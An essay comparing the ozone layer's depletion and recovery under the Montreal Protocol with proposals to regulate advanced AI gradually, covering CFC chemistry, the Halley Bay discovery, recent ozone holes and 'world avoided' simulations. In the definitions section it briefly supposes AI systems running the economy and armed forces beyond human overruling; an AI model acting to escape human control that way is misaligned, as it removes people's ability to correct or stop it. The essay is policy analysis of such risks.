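# Timescales, reversibility and feedback in ozone depletion and AI catastrophe

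## Ozone, the Montreal Protocol and the question about AI

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of industrial gases that thin the ozone layer. Its first limits were modest, but governments tightened them over the following decades as scientists reported new measurements, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take the treaty as evidence that states can govern a dangerous technology together, and some recommend the same method of starting with light rules and strengthening them as knowledge grows. That method needs time, and ozone depletion allowed it because the gases built up over decades and the layer can recover. It is an open question whether serious harm from advanced AI would develop as slowly, and whether it could be repaired.

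### The gases and the treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 9 to 22 miles (roughly 15 to 35 kilometres) up according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). There it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, too much of which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist, went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why ozone was vanishing there. In Your Undivided Attention's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a 2025 podcast episode about ozone and AI, she said that life on Earth would be impossible without an ozone layer.

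Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers long put into spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They react with almost nothing near the ground, which made them safe to handle and also lets them survive the slow drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) behind. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) that results then meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine goes free:

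Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Since chlorine comes out of the cycle unchanged, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. A related cycle runs much faster over Antarctica. Clouds of ice and acid form there in the winter darkness, and reactions on their surfaces turn dormant chlorine compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, the ozone collapses within weeks. The *ozone hole* is the region where this happens. Scientists draw its edge at 220 Dobson units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*), the amount of ozone that would form a layer 2.2 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. CFCs and the other long-lived gases that carry chlorine or bromine up to the stratosphere are called *ozone-depleting substances*.

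*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys treaties that might serve as models for AI, explains that governments committed themselves mainly to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and left the actual limits to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and came into force in 1989. Solomon describes the original deal as a freeze on production at current rates, but the 1987 text froze the main CFCs at their 1986 level and then scheduled a cut to half that level by the end of the 1990s. A complete phase-out came only later, through adjustments, which tighten limits on substances already under control and bind all parties, and amendments, which make changes such as adding new substances and bind only the states that ratify them.

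### Stock and flow

Damage to the ozone layer depends on how much of these gases has accumulated in the air (the *stock*), and only indirectly on how much is released each year (the *flow*). The gas's *atmospheric lifetime* links the two. It is the time the stock takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its original amount once emissions stop. After t years without emissions, a fraction e^(−t/T) of a gas with lifetime T remains. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so about 90% of it would still be in the air ten years after the last release, and about 60% after fifty years.

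Suppose the air holds 100 units of such a gas and industry releases 5 units a year. About 1 unit breaks down each year, so the stock grows by 4. If industry halves its releases, the stock still grows by 1.5 units a year. It stops growing only if industry cuts releases by four fifths, and even then 100 units remain in the air and keep destroying ozone. These figures are invented, but the real gases behave in the same way. The halving that governments agreed on in 1987 could therefore only slow the build-up of chlorine.

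Since then, the stock of ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere has fallen much more slowly than the flow into it. The world has phased out over 99% of these substances, according to the magazine Geographical, yet Steinbrecht (2026) describes their atmospheric concentrations as declining only slowly since about 2000. In the Antarctic stratosphere, concentrations have fallen from their peak by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a bulletin of the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Slow accumulation gives scientists decades to notice the problem, but slow removal prolongs the effects of acting late, because much of the gas released during a year of delay is still in the atmosphere a lifetime later.

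### Warning, response and repair

A *ratchet* is a way of making rules that starts with modest limits and tightens them step by step as evidence arrives. For example, a town might lower its speed limit a little after each year's accident count. A ratchet depends on *feedback*, which is information about the effects of a rule or technology that arrives in time to change the next decision. A patient's temperature reading is feedback because a nurse can use it to adjust treatment, whereas an autopsy comes too late to change that patient's treatment.

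*Warning time* runs from the first accepted sign of a harm to the point after which nobody can undo it. In a house fire, that is the time from the smoke alarm to the collapse of the roof. *Response time* runs from the same sign to the moment when countermeasures stop the harm from growing, which in the fire is when firefighters contain the blaze. The house survives if the response time is shorter than the warning time. In real cases, people disagree about when a sign should be accepted. For ozone, a strict reader would start counting in 1985, when scientists reported the hole, and a generous one in 1974, when chemists first predicted the damage. The stock of chlorine stopped growing around 2000, so the response took about 15 years by the strict count and about 26 by the generous one.

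A harm is *irreversible* if nothing people do afterwards repairs it on a timescale that matters to those affected. The extinction of a species is a clear example. AI already provides a smaller one, the release of an *open-weight model*, which is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone may have copied the parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In the terms of the last section, such a release adds to a stock that never decays.

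An *AI catastrophe* is harm from AI on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society, whether it comes in a single event or through many smaller harms that add up. Examples include a pandemic caused by a pathogen that an AI system helped design, and a world in which AI systems run the economy and the armed forces and people can no longer overrule them.

### The argument

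With these terms the case against copying the Montreal method for AI takes five steps.

1. Signs of ozone depletion appeared well before the damage had passed beyond remedy.
2. The ozone layer could heal once emissions stopped.
3. Measurements of the atmosphere fed back into the rules.
4. Harm from advanced AI may lack one or more of these features.
5. A ratchet that worked for ozone may therefore fail for AI.

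Premise 3 refers to permanent institutions. Solomon describes three groups of experts who wrote reports for the negotiators, one on the science, one on substitute technologies, and one on impacts and costs. The science panel still reports every three or four years and brings emerging problems to the meetings of the treaty's parties, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). One open issue is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting substances used as raw material for other chemicals, which assumes that only about 0.5% of the amount produced escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) question that exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, and the parties can now reconsider it.

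Warning, repair and feedback can each be missing while the others are present. Climate change has come with ample warning but weak correction. Simon Chesterman, a professor of international law in Singapore, calls it a slow-moving crisis on which action remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement (Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance). Damage can also be irreversible despite warning and correction. Biologists may count a species every year, and a government may tighten its hunting rules after every count, but the species still dies out if the rules tighten too slowly.

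Ozone is itself close to a case of repair without warning. According to Solomon, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine calculated in 1974 that continued use of spray cans might change the ozone layer by about 5% in a hundred years. A decade later, scientists found a loss of about 50% over Antarctica. The chemists had identified the right gases, but nobody expected a hole there or anything so large so soon. Premise 1 is therefore weaker than in the usual account. Governments had a general warning about CFCs but none about the hole, and the surprise was survivable because the layer could heal.

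In extreme cases, the features do depend on one another. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Societies can learn from a recoverable catastrophe, though only after terrible harm. An existential one, they write, makes learning from failure "impossible by definition". All the feedback would then have to come beforehand, from tests or from a *warning shot*, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alert governments but small enough to recover from.

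Premise 5 therefore needs more than the claim that AI is different. A ratchet always needs feedback. With feedback, it can work without warning if the damage heals, as it did over Antarctica. It can also work when the damage is irreversible, provided that the response time is shorter than the warning time, because the limits then take hold before the point of no return. It fails when the damage is irreversible and the response time is longer than the warning time. Showing only that AI develops quickly, or only that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, does not show that gradual rules would fail.

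### What writers on AI take from ozone

People who compare the two cases disagree about whether the ozone response was fast. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. Solomon calls the process "anything but instant" and holds that negotiators do best when they go slowly and steadily. They have different intervals in mind. The treaty was signed two years after the hole was reported but thirteen years after the first prediction, and chlorine kept accumulating for more than a decade after the signing.

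Chesterman calls AI "a fast-moving challenge with no consensus" and sees even less willingness to act together on it than on climate. He also thinks that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Combined with the argument above, this implies that if the first real AI crisis is beyond repair, states will act too late. Chesterman sees the main gap in global rules as the lack of red lines (outright prohibitions), above all for AI that people could neither control nor contain.

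Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who host the podcast on which Solomon spoke, are more hopeful. They believe that companies are releasing AI faster than any earlier technology, and they admire the Montreal Protocol because its members could keep adapting it as new problems appeared. Near the end of the conversation, Solomon proposed asking of any such problem how hard a mistake would be to reverse. She said that lead is forever and CFCs last a long time, but that a mistake people can quickly undo is a different matter. One of the hosts agreed and added that where harm is much easier to cause than to reverse, society should take far more precaution at the outset. This advice is in tension with their admiration for the Protocol, which started with weak limits and tightened them, because precaution against permanent harm calls for strong limits at the start. Anyone who wants both approaches has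 to separate the AI harms for which limits can wait for evidence from those for which they cannot.

Other sources use the treaty only as proof that states can agree. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee advanced AI, says briefly that scientists discovered CFCs were making a hole in the ozone layer and the international community agreed to phase them out. This omits the 1987 compromise and the years of tightening that followed, which were the parts that needed time. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a far stricter AI treaty, is more careful, and asks the audience to treat Montreal as a sign that similar things exist, but not to conclude that such a treaty would be normal or easy.

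The evidence on the five premises is uneven, with decades of measurement for ozone but only judgement, small incidents and analogy so far for AI. Instruments in Antarctica have recorded ozone since 1957, and together with satellites they show when the signs appeared and whether the layer is healing. Simulations of a world without the treaty estimate how long governments could safely have waited. Both bear on premises 1 and 2, and the treaty's record of revisions bears on premise 3. The evidence on premise 4 is indirect because there has been no AI catastrophe to measure. Scenarios and expert surveys address how fast one might happen and whether it would be permanent. Tests of AI models may show whether anyone would notice the danger in advance. The incidents of 2026 show how companies and governments react when something goes wrong, and the texts of laws and draft treaties show how quickly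 the rules could change. The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is a matter of decision theory, parts of which researchers have tested on volunteers in laboratory games.

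## Measurements of the ozone layer, 1957 to 2026

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the atmosphere, so instruments can test them. The measurements give fairly good support to premise 2, that the layer could heal, and less to premise 1. Chemists warned of damage eleven years before anyone reported the hole, but official estimates of that damage were shrinking when the hole was found.

### The 1974 prediction and the Academy's estimates

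Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, the Irvine chemists whose warning Solomon recalls, started from measurements by the English scientist James Lovelock. Lovelock had built a detector sensitive enough to find CFC-11 in ordinary air, and on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972 he found it all along the route. The total in the atmosphere was close to all the CFC-11 that industry had ever released, so evidently nothing near the ground was removing it. The only thing Rowland and Molina could find that would destroy it was ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. In *Nature* in June 1974, they estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and forecast that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their levels at the time. They warned that the chlorine released when CFCs broke down would destroy ozone. WMO (2025) dates the first alarm to 1975, when WMO published its own statement,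 a year after the *Nature* paper.

Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, published four estimates of ozone loss in eight years. All four addressed much the same question, which was how much total ozone would eventually fall if the world kept releasing CFCs at a constant rate.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
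| 1979 | about 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

"Eventually" means once the amount in the air has stopped growing, which for CFC-12 takes well over a century. Most of the changes in the estimates came from new laboratory measurements. The models of the time tracked many chemical reactions, and a new measurement of one reaction's speed could shift the estimate by several percentage points. For example, a 1977 measurement of how fast two short-lived compounds, one containing hydrogen and the other nitrogen, react with each other did much to raise the 1979 estimate.

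An official who followed the best available science would therefore have concluded in 1984 that the problem was at most a quarter as large as it had seemed five years earlier. The chemists had not been careless, but all four estimates came from models that treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Better laboratory work on the listed reactions could not have exposed this omission, which made little difference over most of the planet.

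### The Halley Bay record

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a large part of the ozone over Halley Bay, their station at about 76° south, was vanishing every spring. Staff there had measured ozone since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a hand-operated instrument designed in the 1920s. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone there is overhead, the dimmer the first is relative to the second.

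Through the 1960s the average for October, the middle of the southern spring, stayed near 300 Dobson units. By October 1984 it had fallen by a third, to about 200, with nearly all of the loss occurring within a decade. Readings for other seasons had changed much less. Farman at first suspected the ageing instrument, but a replacement sent by the Survey gave the same low figures. A second British station farther north showed a smaller fall. The three scientists also plotted the October averages against the rising concentration of CFCs, with one scale inverted, and the two curves matched closely. This suggested a link, though any two quantities that change steadily over the same years will look related on such a graph.

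The loss at Halley was for one place in one season, whereas the Academy estimated a worldwide average, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Worldwide ozone reached its low in the early 1990s, about 5% below its earlier level. This loss exceeded the 2 to 4% in the 1984 report, and it occurred long before the stock of CFCs was close to the size the report assumed. The last estimate before the discovery was therefore too low even as a worldwide average, and it did not show that the loss would be concentrated over Antarctica.

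### The satellite data and the low readings

A NASA satellite, Nimbus 7, had been mapping ozone every day since late 1978. According to the NASA team's later account, its software stored values below 180 Dobson units but flagged them as doubtful, since nobody had ever recorded one that low. The popular version of the story wrongly has the software throwing these readings away. In 1984 the team noticed that flagged values were piling up over Antarctica in October 1983. They checked them against the ground station at the South Pole, which had mistakenly reported values near 300, and this made the satellite look wrong. The team was preparing to present its findings when the British paper appeared. The NASA maps, published in 1986, showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

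Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese researcher, saw low ozone values from the ground before Farman's group did. He measured them at Syowa station in 1982 and presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984. He had a single year of data, and few people took notice.

According to dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026), a summary of NASA's figures, the lowest value in the satellite's first Antarctic spring, 1979, was 194 Dobson units. By the present definition, a small hole therefore existed six years before anyone reported one. The warning period starts when people accept a sign, and between 1979 and 1985 the only sign was data that its owners had reason to doubt. More instruments would not have helped much. A long series of measurements, made in one place with one method, settled the matter because people trusted it enough to believe a result that seemed absurd.

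### The flights of 1987

The Halley paper showed that ozone had been lost but did not settle the cause, and researchers proposed three explanations. Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that reactions on polar clouds were turning chlorine into its active form. Others thought the winds had changed, so that ozone-poor air was rising from below and displacing ozone-rich air. A third group thought the peak in solar activity around 1980 might have produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone.

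Each of them predicted something different about the air inside the hole, and in August and September 1987 an expedition led by NASA went to measure it. Two aircraft flew south from Punta Arenas in Chile. One was an ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could reach the altitude where the ozone was disappearing. If air was rising from below, it should have carried plenty of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes from the ground, but the instruments found very little, a sign that the air had been sinking. If the sun was responsible, nitrogen oxides should have been abundant, but they were scarce.

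Aircraft measurements supported the chlorine theory. On a flight into the polar air in late August, instruments recorded chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone, at roughly a hundred times its usual concentration, while ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September, more than half the ozone had gone where chlorine monoxide was high, and even small rises in one matched small falls in the other. This sequence is much stronger evidence than the matching curves of 1985, because the suspected cause was present first and the loss followed within weeks in the same air.

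The flight of 16 September took place on the day delegates in Montreal signed the Protocol, and NASA announced the results two weeks later. The negotiators had therefore agreed on their first limits using a thirteen-year-old prediction and evidence of a hole that scientists had not yet explained. Proof of the hole's cause was available only for the revisions.

### Why a gradual cause had an abrupt effect

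Chlorine in the stratosphere had been growing for decades, with no jump in the late 1970s. The sudden effect has to do with the reaction that does most of the damage over Antarctica. The cycle given earlier needs loose oxygen atoms, which are rare in the lower stratosphere when the sun has barely risen. In the polar version two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine with each other, and weak sunlight is enough to break up the result:

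ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
2 (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

The net effect is that two ozone molecules become three molecules of ordinary oxygen. Because the first step needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, its speed grows with the square of their concentration, so ozone disappears four times as fast if active chlorine doubles. The reaction runs for only a few weeks, between the return of sunlight and the warming that evaporates the clouds. At low chlorine levels, spring ends before much ozone is lost, but at somewhat higher levels most of the ozone in the affected layer is gone by October.

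The damage thus had a gradual cause but appeared abruptly, and its location and size were unforeseen. The Academy's record further weakens premise 1, because just before the discovery, the people who had studied the question longest were telling governments to expect less damage than they had previously forecast.

### How long the gases stay

The argument that the ozone layer can recover relies on the decay rule given earlier, x(t) = x₀ · exp(−t/τ), where τ is the atmospheric lifetime. This is about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Fifty years after the last release, exp(−50/52) or 38% of the CFC-11 would remain, compared with 61% of the CFC-12. The time needed to lose half is τ · ln 2, which is 36 years for CFC-11 and 71 years for CFC-12.

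The same formula gives the effect of delay. Suppose governments wait ten years while industry releases CFC-12 at a steady rate. At the end of the decade, about 95% of those ten years' releases are still in the air, and fifty years later about 58% are. For CFC-11 the figures are 91% and 35%. Delay always adds gas, but the amount is limited and roughly proportional to the length of the delay, so a second decade adds about as much as the first. A regulator can therefore tolerate some delay, though the damage from the extra gas need not be proportional to its amount, as the squared reaction shows.

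The decline in the atmosphere is slower than the formula suggests because releases have not stopped. CFC-11 rose from roughly 170 parts per trillion in 1980 to a peak of about 270 in the mid-1990s. If all emissions had ended at the peak, it would have returned to its 1980 level by about 2018, but it has fallen only about half that far. Old insulation and landfills still leak the banned chemicals (NASA, 2025), and some factories secretly kept making CFC-11.

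Since 2000, Antarctic halogens (chlorine and bromine) have fallen by about a third of their excess above the level before the ozone hole. At a constant pace, the rest would take until about 2075 to disappear, and longer if the decline slows, as exponential decay does.

### The holes of 2025 and 2026

NASA reported a small ozone hole in the spring of 2025, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) reported a very large one the following spring. The two seasons give opposite impressions of the ozone layer's recovery.

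| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.9 million km² (9 September) | 27.1 million km² (18 September) |
| Lowest ozone over the South Pole | 147 Dobson units (6 October) | 105 Dobson units (17 October) |
| Rank by average area | fifth smallest since 1992 | seventh largest in 48 years |
| Polar vortex | weaker than normal in August | unusually strong |

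The factor in the last row accounts for most of the difference. The polar vortex is the ring of wind that circles Antarctica in winter and spring and keeps the cold air in. The clouds that activate chlorine form only in that cold. Large weather systems in the lower atmosphere normally send waves upward that disturb the vortex. Amy Butler of NOAA said these waves were especially weak in August and September 2026, so the strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude farther from the pole than usual and enclosed a larger area of cold air. In August 2025 the vortex was weak and the air inside it was warmer.

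Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. Without a treaty, the gases would have kept rising past that peak and the hole would have been larger still. The hole's average area grew by 6.3 million square kilometres between 2025 and 2026, so one year's change in the weather affected its size nearly twice as much as a quarter of a century of falling chlorine. Spread over 26 years, Newman's figure is about 0.13 million square kilometres a year, less than a fortieth of the growth between 2025 and 2026.

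This is why one year's hole is weak evidence of the trend. A. R. Ravishankara, an atmospheric chemist at Colorado State University, said after the 2025 season had begun that a recovery includes both good and bad years, a remark repeated in Adevărul's *Gaura din stratul de ozon de deasupra Antarcticii a ajuns mai mare* (2026). Even two or three years can mislead. In September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026), WMO reported that the hole had been well below its 1990–2010 average in area and depth for two years in a row. The hole that was opening that month became the largest in a decade. The holes of 2020 to 2023 were all relatively large, but those of 2024 and 2025 were smaller.

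The worst year for the ozone hole depends on the measure. NOAA gives 9 September 2000 as the day of the largest hole, while NASA ranks 2006 first by average area over the season. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that the lowest ozone directly above the South Pole was 92 Dobson units, in October 2006. The lowest satellite reading across the whole region was 73 units, in 1994. The 2026 hole was wide and comparatively shallow. The text of Fakti's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026) contradicts its headline by ranking the hole seventh.

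The ozone hole has started later in recent years, which WMO calls "a robust indication of initial recovery". By October there is usually enough chlorine to destroy nearly all the ozone in the affected layer, so a little less chlorine changes the final result only slightly. In September the destruction is still under way, and less chlorine slows it. Solomon and colleagues therefore looked at September, and reported in *Science* in 2016 that the hole in that month had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. They attributed at least half of that to falling chlorine. They also had to account for 2015, when the hole was unusually large because particles from an eruption of Calbuco, a Chilean volcano, had given the chlorine more surfaces to react on.

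When damage is hard to reverse, the choice of measure matters for policy. A regulator who went by the size of each year's ozone hole would have relaxed in 2025 and panicked in 2026. The concentration of ozone-depleting gases is a much clearer signal because it changes smoothly, is close to the cause and responds to policy within a few years. By measuring it, governments can learn whether their limits work long before they could from the hole. AI regulators have no agreed equivalent, a quantity that anyone can measure and that is known to drive the harm.

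### Dates of recovery

Scientists usually define recovery as a return to the level of 1980, before the hole became obvious. The 2022 assessment, sponsored by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, put this at about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic if current policies stay in place. In late 2025 NASA still expected the Antarctic hole to recover in the late 2060s. After the 2026 season, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an ABC Audio report, gave a later date, the 2070s, as did Fakti, provided that countries keep following the rules. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as already issued and its full report as due at the end of 2026.

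The slip in the Antarctic date from 2066 into the 2070s may be partly bad news, but the 2022 assessment gave a wide range, about 2049 to 2078, because the weather could bring the crossing forward or push it back by many years. The 2006 assessment had already moved the Antarctic date from around mid-century to between 2060 and 2075, partly because old equipment contained more CFCs than the previous assessment had assumed. Neither revision put the layer's eventual recovery in doubt, and a ten-year delay is short compared with the century that the gases need to decay.

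Some of the published recovery dates disagree because some give the year in which ozone returns to its 1980 level and others give the year in which halogens do. The dates in the 2022 assessment are for ozone. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, on Reimann and colleagues' figures, leaks from the chemical industry could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, until about 2073. Without the leaks, recovery would come in about 2066, 26 years after the 2040 date that the assessment gives for most of the world. The gap makes sense if the 2066 date is for halogens.

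Total ozone in the middle latitudes may pass its 1980 level while the air still contains a good deal of extra chlorine, because chlorine is only one of the things that control ozone. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. Climate change also speeds up the circulation that carries ozone from the tropics towards the poles. The restored ozone would protect people from sunburn, but it would be poor evidence that the extra chlorine had gone. A large volcanic eruption could still cause further losses while that chlorine remained. The early recovery of ozone is much less pronounced over Antarctica, where cold air helps form the clouds that speed up ozone loss.

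The observations support Premise 2 for the return of both halogens and ozone, but with more certainty for halogens. Halogen levels are already falling, and their well-measured lifetimes imply that they will keep falling as long as emissions stay low. The return of ozone also depends on the climate of the 2060s, which scientists can only model.

### Harm that healing leaves behind

Ultraviolet light damages DNA in skin cells, and the damage adds up over a lifetime, so a cancer may appear decades after the exposure that helped cause it. People who were children in the 1980s and 1990s received extra radiation when the ozone layer was thinnest, and the layer's recovery cannot undo that exposure.

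Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for the United States and north-western Europe in *Nature* in 1996. They projected that if countries kept to the limits agreed by 1992, ozone would reach its minimum around 2000, but the excess of skin cancer would peak about sixty years later, at almost 10% more than would otherwise have occurred. The 10% figure comes from a model and depends on how people behave in the sun as well as on ozone. The delay is more robust, because it follows from the age at which people tend to get skin cancer.

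By the definition used here, ozone depletion was reversible for the atmosphere but not for the people it made ill. Even the mild 2025 season added some ultraviolet exposure. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) reports that the remains of that year's hole drifted towards South America in November and December, when the southern sun is near its highest. Governments could accept a slow start in 1987 without losing the ozone layer, but the slow start led to more cancers, most of which doctors had yet to diagnose.

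## Simulations of a world without the Montreal Protocol

Researchers estimate how much longer governments could have waited to act by running "world avoided" simulations, which model the atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol. In these simulations, ozone loss becomes severe across the whole planet by about 2040. Over the tropics, the ozone layer changes little for decades and then collapses within a few years.

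### How the runs work

A chemistry-climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the winds, temperature, sunlight and chemical reactions in each, a few minutes at a time. It has to calculate them together because ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. When ozone disappears, the air cools, the winds shift, and the reactions that destroy ozone change speed. Michael Prather and colleagues published an early estimate of ozone loss without the Protocol in 1996, using a model whose winds could not respond to these changes, and they stopped it when global loss reached 10%.

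Researchers run the same model several times and change only the ozone-depleting substances. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) reports four runs. One followed the gases observed up to 2004, one continued into the future under the treaty, and one held chlorine at its 1960 level. In the fourth, production of eleven gases grew by 3% a year from 1974 to 2065, which doubles it every 23 years. This run leaves out the treaty and also any response to Rowland and Molina's 1974 warning. The 3% rate is cautious, since CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year until 1974.

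Bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine, so the team put both on one scale:

equivalent chlorine = chlorine + 60 × bromine

Under the treaty, equivalent chlorine peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion around 2002. In the simulation without regulation, it reached 11.5 parts per billion in 2020 and 29.6 in 2050.

### Ozone loss across the planet

In the unregulated run, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The global average fell from about 315 Dobson units in 1974 to about 110 in 2065. It dropped below 220, the ozone-hole threshold, shortly before 2040. A second hole had opened over the Arctic by 2020, and the Antarctic hole eventually lasted all year. Newman and colleagues also calculated the UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns skin and is considered extreme at 11 or above. At noon in July in the northern middle latitudes, the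 index neared 15 by 2040 and exceeded 30 by 2065. Pale skin would have burned in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

Global average ozone fell roughly in proportion to equivalent chlorine. The decline steepened after 2040 only because the gases were accumulating faster, and each extra unit did about the same damage as the one before. Proportional harm suits a ratchet of progressively stricter controls, because regulators can estimate from a small loss what a larger amount of gas would do. Ozone in the tropics did not follow this pattern.

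### The collapse over the tropics

In one simulation, ozone about 20 kilometres above the equator declined slowly until the early 2050s, then dropped to almost nothing between 2052 and 2058. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, found a similar collapse, beginning in the 2040s, with an independent model that simulated the ocean as well as the atmosphere. They increased ozone-depleting gases in the model by 3.5% a year from 1985.

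The collapse starts when greenhouse gases strengthen the slow upward flow of air in the tropics. The rising air expands and cools. When it reaches about −78°C, reactions on acid droplets begin to activate chlorine, as they do over Antarctica. The ozone thins and absorbs less sunlight, so the air cools further, which activates still more chlorine.

Garcia and colleagues tested how much depended on this loop by switching off the surface reactions over the tropics. The ozone still collapsed, but five to ten years later than it had with those reactions. The underlying cause was that chemical reactions came to destroy ozone much faster than rising air could replace it. Early in the century, rising air replaced the ozone in this layer every 100 to 150 days, while chemical destruction would have taken 300 to 500 days, so it made little difference. As chlorine and bromine accumulated, the destruction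 time fell to less than 150 days in the mid-2040s and about 30 days by the early 2050s.

Tropical ozone levels alone would have given no cause for alarm for forty years, although the destruction time was falling throughout. Measurements of ozone-depleting gases in the air would have given a much earlier warning. In 2030 most of the world still had as much ozone overhead as the tropics have today, but by 2060 nowhere had more than 150 Dobson units. Garcia and colleagues conclude that ecosystems would have had little chance to adapt.

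### Stopping emissions in 2057

Garcia and colleagues also asked whether the collapse could be reversed. They repeated the run up to 2057, when the tropical layer was already failing, and then stopped all emissions at once. Each gas decayed at the rate set by its atmospheric lifetime. The table gives the total ozone overhead in Dobson units.

| Place | 2057 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Equator | about 150 | 200 to 215 |
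| 50° south | under 120 | almost 220 |
| South Pole | about 50 | 60 to 100 |

In the lower stratosphere over the equator, ozone returned to its level under the treaty in five years. Most of the bromine there came from methyl bromide, which lasts less than a year, and much of the chlorine came from gases that last from 5 to 45 years. Air reaching the poles first travels through the upper stratosphere, where stronger sunlight breaks up long-lived gases such as CFC-12. CFC-12 fell by only an eighth between 2057 and 2070, so the polar loss persisted. Nearly all of the extra surface warming also persisted, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

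Even a response that late would therefore have saved much of the layer, which supports premise 2. It would not have undone the years of intense ultraviolet light, and according to the paper, a recovery over decades would not avert severe environmental damage. An overnight stop is also the most favourable case, because real factories take years to convert and old equipment goes on leaking.

### What the treaty had prevented by the 2010s

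Estimating what the treaty has already achieved requires much less extrapolation than projecting its future effects. For *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues ran a model with the actual weather but let ozone-depleting gases keep growing after 1987. In their simulation, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. A deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the spring of 2011, after an unusually cold winter, with ozone values below 120 Dobson units.

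The treaty's largest benefit may be that it protected plants' ability to absorb carbon dioxide, which had little part in the case for adopting it. Ultraviolet light slows plant growth, and plants and soils take up a good part of the carbon dioxide that people emit. Paul Young and colleagues, in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (2021), estimated that without the treaty, damage to plants would have left an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by the end of the century. That would add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming, on top of about 1.7°C from the ozone-depleting substances themselves. The range is wide because nobody has grown forests under such intense radiation, so the team had to extrapolate from experiments with much smaller doses. Mark England and Lorenzo Polvani (2023) estimated that by limiting ozone-depleting substances, the treaty is delaying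 the first ice-free Arctic summer by up to 15 years.

### Growth rates, governments and checks

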